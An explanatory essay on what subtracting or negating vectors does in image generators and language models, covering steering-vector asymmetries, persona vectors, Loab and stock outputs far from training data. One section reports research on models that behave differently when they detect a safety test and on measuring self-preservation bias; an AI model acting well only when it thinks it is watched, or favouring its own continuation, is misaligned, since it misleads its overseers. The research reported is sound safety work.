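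Some commercial generators instead use a language model to interpret the request. *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation* (Willison, 2025) says that OpenAI's gpt-image-1 produces images piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. Google Cloud says that its Nano Banana models reason about the prompt before they draw. Nano Banana Pro has no negative prompt, so *How do I write a good negative prompt?* (Bowers) recommends adding phrases such as "no text" to the main prompt. Runware's *GPT Image 2* guide says that such phrases work in that model, though it gives no measurements, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to include constraints in their descriptions. The two large benchmarks did not test these newer OpenAI models, which may handle "no" better than the figures above suggest.

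Users can also remove the object afterwards. Black Forest Labs notes that "Remove the cat from the sofa" works as an editing request because it asks for a change to an existing picture. When Guo and Du generated pictures with a fast model and then had a second model edit out the unwanted part, they succeeded in 49% of cases. That is close to value sign flip's rate, but the two steps took about 55 seconds per picture instead of three.

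## Does subtracting a steering vector suppress or reverse a behaviour?

A negative prompt steers an image generator by subtracting one prediction from another. Researchers steer language models in a similar way, by adding vectors to the model's activations or subtracting them as it writes. In theory, if adding a vector makes a chatbot more flattering, subtracting it should make the chatbot more candid. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues presented this as a way to control the degree of a behaviour precisely, by adding a positive or negative multiple of the vector. Later tests found that adding and subtracting a vector often have unequal effects, and that either can shift the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

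### One-sided and two-sided contrasts

The simplest method is activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations at the same layer. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it at that layer while the model processed a new prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

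Whether subtracting a steering vector produces the opposite behaviour depends on the two prompts used to make the vector. Suppose that loving text sits at +1 on a line, indifferent text at 0 and hateful text at −1. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector has length 2, so subtracting half of it from indifferent text gives −1, which is hateful. A topic such as weddings, like the concept of an animal, has no opposite, so its line has only a positive side. Subtracting its vector from text about weddings removes the topic, but subtracting it from any other text gives a negative value that doesn't correspond to anything.

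Turner and colleagues' vector contrasting the word "weddings" with a blank space was one-sided in this way. Adding it at the best layer made GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion weights, write about weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% normally. They also measured how the vector changed word probabilities across about 500,000 tokens of web text. The largest increases were mainly for words about weddings, while the largest decreases were smaller and were for words with no obvious theme. Reversing the vector would therefore probably favour a mix of unrelated words, like the reversed "clean" feature on Neuronpedia.

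Sentiment has two sides, and Turner and colleagues could steer it both ways. They gave two models the openings of film reviews and measured how often the continuation had the opposite sentiment:

| Model | Positive to negative, unsteered | Positive to negative, steered | Negative to positive, unsteered | Negative to positive, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 44.5% | 56.4% |
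| Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 66.9% |

Steering towards negative reviews had a larger effect than steering towards positive ones in OPT (26 percentage points versus 12), but a smaller effect in Llama 3 (13 versus 25). So even for a two-sided property, success in one direction is a poor predictor of the size of the effect in the other. Steering also made the text less fluent in all four cases.

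### The cheese vector

A much smaller network shows the asymmetry more clearly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so the network learned to head both for cheese and for that corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to the corner instead.

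Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by recording the activations about halfway through the network at the start of a maze, with and without the cheese, and taking the difference. They tested the vector in 100 mazes at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

The arithmetic suggests why. Let *a* be the activation with cheese and *b* the activation without it, so the cheese vector is *a* − *b*. Subtracting it from *a* gives

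*a* − (*a* − *b*) = *b*

At the starting square, subtracting the vector from *a*, the activation with cheese, gives exactly *b*, the activation for the same maze without cheese, so the later layers behave as if there were no cheese. At other squares the match is only approximate, but Mini and colleagues found that subtraction often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector gives 2*a* − *b*, which no maze produces. The network has already detected the cheese, and a stronger signal apparently doesn't make the cheese more attractive.

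The pattern was reversed for a "top-right vector", which they made by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached higher up in the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the network away. By the same reasoning, addition gives roughly the activation for a maze with the longer path, while subtraction removes a path that was never there. (This assumes that the vector points from the original maze to the altered one. The paper's formula has the opposite order, which may be a misprint.)

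In both cases, the direction that worked led to an activation that the network produces for a real maze. Subtracting a vector should therefore suppress a behaviour when the input already contains what the vector represents, and otherwise do little or have unpredictable effects. None of these effects is a reversal of the behaviour. Subtracting the cheese vector made the network ignore the cheese, but did not make it avoid the cheese.

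### When "absent" is not zero

The temperature examples showed that setting a component to zero is a mistake if zero is not the property's neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that researchers make this mistake when they assume that zero means a concept is absent. They point out that typical activations are often far from the origin and that the usual level of most behaviours is not "none". They therefore measure the amount of a concept from a reference point *v*₀:

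α = *r* · (*v* − *v*₀) / ‖*r*‖²

where *v* is the activation and *r* is the concept's direction. A function with such a shifted starting point is called affine. Suppose that a trait's component averages 8 in text that shows the trait and 5 in text that does not, so that *r* has length 3. If *v*₀ is the average activation for text without the trait, then α is 0 at a component of 5 and 1 at a component of 8. Setting α to 0 brings both kinds of text to 5. This corrects the zero point, but it doesn't help if the direction itself is wrong for some inputs.

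### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most research on steering now uses Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition, which averages over many contrasts instead of relying on one. Each contrast is a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. Researchers run the model once with each answer, record the activation at the answer letter, and take the difference. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Each letter marks the answer that shows the behaviour half the time, so that the vector doesn't simply represent the difference between A and B.

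In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 40 sets of questions and two chat models, with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. They added each vector at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much higher the positive answer scored than the negative one. A vector's steerability is the slope of this lead as the multiple increases. If the lead is 1 point without steering and 3 points at a multiple of 1, the slope is about 2.

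On some inputs the slope was negative, so adding the vector made the behaviour less likely and subtracting it made the behaviour more likely. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable, and in several of the 40 sets almost half the inputs were. An average slope can hide this. If half the inputs have a slope of +3 and the other half −1, the average is +1, and the vector appears to work.

Some of the variation came from which letter or word marked the positive answer, not from the behaviour. For one set of questions, the models were easier to steer towards the positive answer when it was B, and for another when it was A. Similar differences appeared between "Yes" and "No". Balancing the letters during training did not prevent these differences. Tan and colleagues left a large part of the variation unexplained in many sets.

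The vectors transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions. Across the question sets, steerability under the original and changed prompts correlated at 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.69 in the larger one. But transfer was better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety uses, where the purpose is usually to move a model away from its default behaviour.

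*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for ways to predict which vectors would be unreliable, using 36 of these question sets and the smaller model. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions across questions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. The first condition matters because the vector is an average. Suppose the difference along some direction is +1 for three-quarters of the questions and −1 for the rest. The average is +0.5, and adding it moves the last quarter of the questions away from their own positive answers. Seven styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to solve the problem.

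Whether steering works also depends on where the activation starts. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failures, 30% to 90% of the total depending on the model family, were on prompts whose activations already lay on the negative side of the steering direction. A fixed step may be too short for these prompts. For example, a step of +3 moves an activation from −4 only to −1. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the model was so sensitive to small changes at the steered layer that steering had almost no consistent effect. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) therefore uses a model's activations to predict, before the model has written its full answer, whether a particular steering attempt will succeed.

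These results mean that subtracting a flattery vector could make a model's average answer more candid while many users receive more flattery than before. An average score is therefore not enough to show that the method is safe. A developer also needs to know what share of inputs led to more flattery, and whether those inputs have something in common, such as a topic or a type of user.

### Vectors with the wrong sign

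Subtracting a steering vector sometimes promotes the concept that the vector detects. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) made a separate vector for each attention head in three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Some vectors detected a concept very well, in that texts showing the concept scored higher along the vector than texts that did not. Yet adding these vectors consistently suppressed the concept, and subtracting them promoted it. This happened, for example, with short-sightedness, a preference for immediate rewards, in Olmo 3.

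Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured the effect on later heads that also detect the concept. Adding an ordinary vector made the later heads respond as if more of the concept were present, while adding an inverted one made them respond as if it were absent. The researchers describe this as a symptom of the inversion, not its cause. One possible cause is that a head detects a concept in order to counteract it, like the heads mentioned earlier that lower the scores of the words they read from.

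The symptom is still useful, because it appears before the model writes anything. Torop and colleagues calculated

κ = average change in the later head's score / normal spread of that score

and reversed the vectors for which adding the concept in one head reduced it in the later ones. They applied this to a well-known method that steers the heads with the best detection scores. The corrected version did better in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9% to 138%.

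This result and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. The 2026 paper argues that nobody can predict the sign of a steering effect from the difference vector alone. Its proof relies on the fact that different combinations of underlying concepts can produce the same difference vector. Torop and colleagues had more information than the vector because they ran the later layers and observed the response.

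Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer a different explanation, based on curvature. They treat the model's loss (here, how unlikely it is to begin its answer with a chosen word) as a function *L* of the steering vector *v*. For a small change *u* to the vector,

*L*(*v* + *u*) ≈ *L*(*v*) + *g* · *u* + ½ *u*ᵀ*Hu*

where *g* is the slope and *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature. Along "sharp" directions the curvature is strong, and a tiny change to the vector can have a large effect that differs from one input to the next. Along "flat" directions the effect is small but consistent. The sharpest direction had at least 50 times the curvature of the flattest in every case, and up to 3,727 times.

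They made contrast vectors in three models with seven or eight billion weights for four tasks: writing positively, disagreeing honestly with misconceptions, answering provocations respectfully, and refusing harmful requests. They report that the vectors for three of the tasks had the wrong sign at most layers, though not in every model. The vector for honest disagreement was inverted in all three models, but the vector for respectful answers was inverted only in Llama.

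The evidence for inversion is weaker than this summary suggests. The score is the probability of a word that signals the intended behaviour minus the probability of one that signals its opposite. A negative score need not mean that steering reversed the behaviour, since the model may have preferred the second word without steering. The random-vector control suggests the same problem, because a random direction should push about half of the inputs each way, but Azizi and colleagues counted 60% to 86% as moving the wrong way in most conditions. Some of the inverted scores were also close to zero, such as −0.028 for honest disagreement in Mistral and −0.010 for respectful answers in Llama.

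To address this, they project the 15 sharpest directions out of the steering vector. This removes only 1% to 5% of its squared length, so the new vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original. But when the models wrote longer answers, the new vector did better in all 25 conditions tested. At one layer of Mistral, the score for positive writing rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Two vectors with almost the same direction can therefore have quite different effects.

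Reversing the inverted vectors was less effective than cleaning them. On honest disagreement, the cleaned vector beat the reversed one in eight of ten conditions, though it only reduced the loss of honesty that the standard vector had caused. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the sharp part disrupts the model whatever its sign. Part of the cleaned vector's advantage may come from disturbing the model less, since in Llama it changed next-word probabilities only a quarter to a third as much as the standard vector did. Torop and colleagues got better results from sign flips because they chose them separately for each attention head, whereas Azizi and colleagues reversed one vector for a whole layer.

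### What a steering vector contains

Finding out what a steering vector represents before using it could help avoid such surprises. Sparse autoencoders split activations into features that people can often interpret, but Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that they give misleading results for steering vectors for two reasons.

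The first is that the autoencoder was trained on complete activations, and a steering vector falls outside that distribution. The vector is the difference between two activations. It is much shorter than either and lacks everything they had in common, including components present in the model's activations regardless of the text. The autoencoder adds a fixed correction for these components, and when they are missing, the correction shows up as active features.

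Mayne and colleagues demonstrated this with a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in a Gemma model with two billion weights. The autoencoder's two strongest features for this vector had strengths of 95.0 and 36.3. When they gave it a vector of zeros instead, the same two features were strongest, at 89.1 and 35.9. Most of the apparent interpretation was therefore unrelated to corrigibility. Lengthening the vector does not help, because it does not restore the missing components.

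The second reason is the negative amounts mentioned earlier. To find out how common negative amounts are, Mayne and colleagues split the positive and negative prompts into features separately and compared the results. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they took the 100 features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt. Between 44 and 58 of these were stronger on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should reduce them.

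The autoencoder may also represent a reduction in one feature as an increase in another. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so its true amount in the vector is a negative number, −*a*. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the direction of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt. The vector's component along feature 3517 is therefore about −*a* × −0.82 = 0.82*a*, which is positive. As a result, the autoencoder gives feature 3517 a misleading positive value and feature 14004 a value of zero.

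Adding a sycophancy vector strengthens about half of the affected features and weakens the rest. Subtracting it does the reverse, so besides removing sycophancy, it strengthens whatever was typical of the negative examples. That might be honesty, but it could include bluntness or a tendency to answer "No". Choosing the negative examples is therefore as important as choosing the positive ones.

### Subtracting a trait or adding it during training

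Training can make traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts) worse, and developers may want to suppress them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" for such traits in 2025. A developer can subtract a trait's vector whenever the trained model writes. Alternatively, the developer can add the vector during training and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

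Adding a trait's vector during training can prevent the model from learning that trait. Suppose the training examples show a sycophancy level of 1 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they raise the level to 1. If the vector already raises it to 1, training doesn't need to change the weights in that respect, and the model returns to 0 once the developer removes the vector. The finished model also runs without any interference with its activations. Chen and Arditi later recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

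Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested both uses on three open models. Training on examples of a trait raised its level from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table shows the levels after preventative steering at the highest strength they tried, and the range of MMLU scores across all strengths.

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU |
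|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

Preventative steering had little effect on general ability, but it removed only part of the trait, and in Llama it hardly reduced hallucination. The vector probably represents only some of what the examples teach, so the model still learns the rest during training.

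Subtraction seems to have done much better, with trait levels below 6% in every model, but Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models, in which the traits were already uncommon, rather than from the models trained to show them. We therefore can't tell from these figures which method would better repair a badly trained model. We also can't tell how much subtraction reduces general ability, because Tang and colleagues measured MMLU only for preventative steering. They did score the coherence of the answers, which stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama at the highest strength, which lowered it to 40%.

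Preventative steering also affected behaviour it was not meant to change. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one standard test fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, much more than hallucination itself did. This may be largely because steering prevented the training examples from damaging the models' safeguards. With the sycophancy vector, the same measure rose slightly in Llama, from 8.2% to 11.9%, while another safety test showed a small improvement. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large changes are good reason to test a steered model for more than the targeted trait.

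*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with persona vectors, concludes that the common picture of a trait as a slider is not the best one. Unlike a slider, the vectors in these studies often have no known zero and change more than one thing.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

During safety testing, models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test, and a model that behaves well only for that reason would seem safer than it is. If subtracting a steering vector could remove this awareness, researchers could see how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real.

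*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) made a steering vector from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:". Subtracting 0.6 times the vector at selected layers reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test from 14% to 11%. Steering all 64 layers had made the model incoherent in early trials, so a larger intervention was not practical.

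Addition has a clearer effect. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), pushing activations towards the test side of a similar direction made several models say more often that they were being tested. The rate was close to zero in most of the models before steering, so subtraction would have had little to remove. Very strong steering damaged the output, and one model sometimes returned empty answers.

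*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to check its test of how far models favour their own continued operation. If models were hiding this bias because they recognized the test, suppressing their awareness of it should have raised their scores. Suppression left the score of one model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron, almost unchanged. Increasing awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of answers containing words about testing from 0.8% to 5.2%.

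The second result makes the first harder to interpret. It suggests that Nemotron shows less bias when it treats the situation as a test, although strong steering might also have lowered the score by disrupting the model. Suppression may have failed only because there was hardly any awareness to suppress, just as the maze network did not have a longer path to remove. The failure therefore doesn't rule out that awareness affects the scores of models that recognize tests more often. Even when subtraction reduces how many answers mention a test, the model may still recognize the test without writing about it, so researchers need to check its behaviour and activations as well as what it writes.

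## Why do different "opposites" lead to the same strange outputs?

Negating unrelated concepts sometimes produces the same odd output. An artist who asked an image generator for opposites kept getting the same face, a language model gave the same few definitions for thousands of meaningless vectors, and chatbots steered far from their usual character began to write in a mystical style. Much of this evidence has simpler explanations than a pull towards certain outputs, which is what people imply when they call these outputs "attractors", as they often do. The simpler explanations differ from case to case.

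### Loab

In April 2022 the artist Steph Maj Swanson gave an image generator the prompt "Brando::-1", using the negative weight to request a picture as unlike the actor Marlon Brando as possible. The generator produced a skyline logo with the meaningless lettering "DIGITA PNTICS". To see whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, Swanson then entered a short description of the logo, again with a weight of −1. The pictures all seemed to show the same older woman, who looked distressed and had red patches on her cheeks. Swanson named her Loab, after the lettering in one of the pictures.

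Swanson then combined a picture of Loab with a friend's picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, using only the images as a prompt. The resulting pictures were extremely gory. When Swanson combined these with other pictures, Loab kept appearing, sometimes several generations after she seemed to have vanished. Swanson suggested that Loab occupied an isolated region of the generator's internal space, close to violent images.

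Swanson's second request unsurprisingly failed to return to Brando, because its prompt was a few words about a logo and contained no information about him. Flipping the sign of the original vector twice would have restored it. A photograph of a face is also a reasonable opposite of a logo, since logos are flat and tidy and rarely include skin. Why the same face kept appearing is harder to explain. A negative weight pushes without limit, which can make pictures strange but does not necessarily make them alike. In the earlier Gaussian examples, the repelled pictures were at least as varied as ordinary ones.

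Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that there is much to explain. Swanson never disclosed which generator produced Loab, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Swanson made hundreds of Loab pictures, chose which to publish, and didn't count how often Loab failed to appear. Swanson recognized "Loabness" even in pictures without the red cheeks, and nobody checked this judgement with an independent measure, such as face-recognition software.

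Loab's persistence is the weakest part of the evidence, because most of the later pictures came from prompts that contained her image or one derived from it. Suppose that each new picture takes half its vector from each of two earlier pictures. Loab's share then falls to about 3% after five rounds of mixing with unrelated pictures, but it can stay much higher if the artist keeps choosing the results that look most like her. A picture's vector may also retain some of her features after a viewer can no longer see them, which would let her reappear later. The violence might come from combining a distressed, damaged-looking face with other images, and from the artist's interest in the most disturbing results. Loab is therefore an anecdote, and a proper test would use a public model, run many positive, negative and empty prompts from different random starting points, and count how often the same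 face appeared.

### Defining vectors that are not words

*Mapping the semantic void* (Watkins, 2023) describes a more systematic case. GPT-J's token embeddings contain a direction for each first letter. Watkins subtracted different multiples of the "starts with H" component from the embedding of "hatred" and asked the model to define the result. When the component was removed or reversed, the model still gave the definition as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. When Watkins subtracted 40 times the component, the definition became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". The definitions of other words changed in similar ways, even when Watkins moved the embeddings in random directions, so the first letter was not the cause.

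The outputs depended on a point's distance from the mean of all 50,257 token embeddings. Almost all tokens are about 1 unit from this mean. Watkins chose 100 random points at each of 112 distances, substituted each for a word's embedding in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' would be", and recorded GPT-J's definitions.

| Distance from the mean embedding | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
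| About 1 | People in groups, power and authority, states of being |
| About 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, pieces of cloth or metal, alongside royalty and religious groups |
| Above 500 | A person who belongs to a group with some common characteristic |

The same themes clearly recur, though the boundaries between them are rough because they overlap and Watkins chose the keywords for counting them after reading the definitions. In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), Watkins repeated the test on GPT-J and 15 other models with at most 12 billion weights, none of them trained as a chatbot. All 16 produced definitions about group membership. Nine produced the exact phrase "a person who is not a member of the clergy", and eight defined some point as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. At large distances, however, five of the models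 wrote nonsense.

In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins had GPT-J define points along straight lines that started at the mean and passed through real tokens. The token for "broccoli" is about 1 unit from the mean, but GPT-J defined points on its line as a vegetable up to a distance of 145. Just beyond that, the definition changed abruptly to a person in a group with shared attitudes, beliefs and practices. For "transistor", the change came between 126.42 and 126.47. A similar change occurred halfway to the mean, where the definition for "broccoli" briefly became a member of the British royal family before the definitions turned generic. A vector can therefore keep its meaning very far off-distribution, as long as it lies in the same direction from the mean as a real word.

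### Away from the Assistant

The clearest measurements come from chatbots. Developers train chatbots to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but they can also play other characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers push a model away from the assistant character. It covers three models with 27 to 70 billion weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

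They had each model answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and oracle, with five different instructions for each role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model was playing the part. They then calculated

Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

This direction closely matched the one along which the roles differed most. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were near the Assistant's end. Bards, tricksters and prophets were at the opposite end in Gemma, and ghosts, hermits and wraiths were there in Llama.

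Lu and colleagues tested the effect of moving along the axis by telling the models to act in 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger, and asking questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually answered as an AI that could help with the role. Subtracting a moderate amount of the axis made them more likely to answer as the character. Qwen often made up a human life, including a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma more often gave nonhuman identities, and Llama gave human and nonhuman ones equally often.

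Stronger subtraction made the models more alike. Llama and Gemma changed to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen eventually did too. Gemma, in the role of a judge, described itself as "forged in the fires of the Legal Forge". Lu and colleagues measured this shift by having a second language model sort the answers into categories, including one for this esoteric style. However, they created that category after noticing the pattern, and none of the three models was among the most capable available.

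The list of roles helps to explain where the models ended up. Suppose the Assistant is at 1 on the axis and the average role is at 0. Subtracting the whole axis once moves the Assistant to 0. Subtracting it twice moves the Assistant to −1, well past the average role and towards the ghosts and bards. The mystical voice is therefore partly a result of including such characters in the list used to build the axis. A list of only human professions might have produced a different opposite.

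The list cannot be the whole explanation, because the axis also affects models without chatbot training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, the models wrote more about supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less about spiritual or religious purposes. Some of the contrast between the Assistant and the mystic therefore comes from the ordinary text the models first trained on.

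The theatrical voice also appears without any steering. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 3 4B for sparse autoencoder features that separate an assistant's answers from role play and fiction. They found two early features that were active in most role play and stories but in fewer than 8% of ordinary assistant answers. Strengthening these features made the text more literary, and reversing them restored the plain assistant style. When users expressed stress, one of the features became active in 23% of the assistant's answers, and some answers with this feature included stage directions or theatrical language.

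This suggests that steering away from the Assistant can switch on a style that the model already uses for fiction. The evidence for this is limited, though. Danilov and colleagues reversed 15 features that made text more like the Assistant's, and only four produced narrative effects. They studied much smaller models than Lu and colleagues, and confirmed their main findings in one other model, Llama 3.1 8B.

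### Hubs for negated vectors

When a program has to choose from a fixed list of words, two different negated vectors can easily have the same nearest neighbour. We can show this by adding a third coordinate to the earlier example, so that hot is (10, 3, 0) and cold is (10, −3, 0). We also add a third word, C = (10, 0, 8), which has no temperature but differs from both words in the new coordinate. The table shows the cosine between each negated vector and each word.

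| Flipped vector | Hot | Cold | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −hot | −1.00 | −0.83 | −0.75 |
| −cold | −0.83 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

The highest number in both rows is −0.75, so a search for the nearest word to either flipped vector returns C. C is nearest because hot and cold are more similar to each other than either is to C. By this measure, C is the "most opposite" word to both, although it has nothing to do with temperature. It is a hub for the flipped vectors, meaning an item that is the nearest neighbour of unusually many queries.

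Reflecting about the mean does not always solve the problem. The mean of the three words is (10, 0, 2.67), and reflecting hot about it gives (10, −3, 5.33). This point has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with C and 0.89 with cold, so C is again the nearest word. If the list also contained (10, 0, −8) to balance C, the mean would be (10, 0, 0) and the reflection of hot would land exactly on cold.

The same thing can happen in a large vocabulary whose vectors share a common part *m*, as they do in word2vec's narrow cone. If *r* is whatever distinguishes one word from the rest, the word's vector is *m* + *r*, and its flipped vector gives an item *t* the score

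−(*m* + *r*) · *t* = −*m* · *t* − *r* · *t*

The term −*m* · *t* is the same for every word one negates. When *m* is large, this term dominates, so the items that point least in the shared direction keep appearing as "opposites" of different words. This may be why a basketball came out as the "opposite" of a unicorn.

Hubs also occur in ordinary searches, where they tend to lie near the centre of the data instead of at its edge. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions. On average, a photograph was the top result for five captions, but the most common one was the top result for 102.

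Subtracting one fixed vector from many different inputs can create hubs as well. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, showed this in CLIP, whose image and text vectors form two separate groups. Engineers sometimes try to bring the groups together by calculating the vector *g* from the average text to the average image, subtracting α*g* from every image vector *x* and adding α*g* to every text vector *t*. The score becomes

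(*x* − α*g*) · (*t* + α*g*) = *x* · *t* + α(*x* · *g*) − α(*g* · *t*) − α²‖*g*‖²

To classify an image, CLIP compares its score with the text for every class. Only the first and third terms can change the ranking, and the third does not depend on the image. Each class therefore receives a fixed bonus or penalty for every image, which can outweigh the image's own content when α is large. (CLIP also rescales the vectors afterwards, so the formula is an approximation.)

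On ten sets of images, the worst correction turned 33,804 correct answers into wrong ones. On average, five classes received 67.2% of these new errors, compared with 39.1% under the best correction. The strong shift therefore concentrated the errors, although both averages include two sets with only ten classes, where five would receive half the errors even if they were evenly spread. The bonus also predicted which classes would become hubs. When Sato and colleagues cancelled it, the predictions became less concentrated in every set, and accuracy partly recovered in most. This is good evidence that the fixed shift caused the hubs.

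Hubs cannot directly explain Loab, because an image generator produces a new picture instead of choosing one from a list. They are more relevant to the Assistant Axis, because subtracting the same vector from every activation could favour the same words in a language model's vocabulary whatever the question. But that subtraction happens halfway through the network, so the later layers can turn it into a consistent character and not just a few favoured words. GPT-J's stock definitions need another explanation, because Watkins moved the points in many random directions, so no fixed vector gave the same words an advantage.

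### Far from the training data

Training teaches a network to distinguish between vectors that occur in its data, but does little to make it distinguish between other vectors. A large region that contains none of the vectors from training may therefore produce only a few kinds of output. A reader of Watkins's first post suggested this explanation for the stock definitions.

A simple classifier behaves this way. If it learns to label points below 5 "cold" and points above 5 "hot", it will also label 50 and 5,000 "hot", even though its training data included nothing like them. Strong steering could likewise push many prompts across the same boundary, after which moving further would change little. But an empty region doesn't have to produce coherent text, and some models wrote nonsense at large distances. The emptiness also doesn't explain why the definitions are about groups of people or small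 round objects.

Several readers pointed to layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. An embedding 1,000 times too long might otherwise overwhelm the layer. The rescaled vector may still be unusual in other ways.

In Watkins's measurements, the mean embedding has a length of 1.718, and a typical token differs from it by a vector of length 1 at about a right angle. By a rough calculation, the mean therefore accounts for 1.718²/(1.718² + 1²), or about 75%, of a token's squared length. This share falls to about 3% for a point 10 units from the mean and 0.03% for a point 100 units away. After rescaling, distant points keep almost none of what real tokens have in common. One reader speculated that this common part signals that a concept is present.

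The results for "broccoli" count against that idea, because GPT-J could still define the vegetable when the common part had almost disappeared. The abrupt change near 145 is also hard to attribute to direction, since direction along the line changes by only about half a degree between distances of 100 and 200. Length may still matter, because each layer rescales only a copy of the vector and adds its result to the original. If the original is extremely long, these additions hardly alter it, and later layers receive little more than the raw embedding. This could explain why the model eventually stops retrieving the word's meaning, but Watkins did not test this explanation.

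Watkins responded to the argument from normalization by asking for a definition of an empty string. The prompt, 'A typical definition of "" would be "', contains only ordinary tokens and no artificial vector. GPT-J completed it with a definition of a person in a group who shared a common characteristic or trait. The original version of GPT-4, before it was trained as a chatbot, produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy" for this prompt and about a dozen versions of it.

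In the 2024 study, Watkins concludes that these answers rule out a central role for normalization. They show only that a model can produce the stock definitions without an artificial vector. Normalization could still have an effect when there is such a vector, because the model could lose a word's meaning in that case and have no word to define in the other. In both cases, the model must write a definition without information about what it is defining.

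### Falling back on common patterns

A language model that has no information about the word can still use the rest of the prompt, which calls for a definition. Many definitions describe a person or an object, so a description of either is a sensible guess. Changing the prompt's wording changes the guess, as this explanation predicts. The word "means", for example, seems to make a verb more likely. When Watkins used "According to the dictionary, '…' means" for points very close to the mean, about 90% of the answers were "to be" or "to become". With a similar prompt that named Webster's Dictionary and left the quotation marks empty, GPT-4 answered with a phrase about digging a hole.

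The way a model chooses words can exaggerate its preference for such guesses. In some of these tests the model always chose the most probable next token, and in others it sampled with a strong preference for probable ones. If 10% of plausible definitions begin with "a person who" and no other opening accounts for more than 5%, a model that always takes the most probable token will begin every definition this way. The same exaggeration can happen again at the next choice.

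One reader of the 2024 study used this to explain the religious definitions. Each word in "a member of the Church of" is a likely continuation of the words before it, and few names are likely after "Church of". When Watkins gave GPT-4 the start of such a sentence, up to the word "Church", more than 30% of its continuations named the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and almost all the rest named the Church of England.

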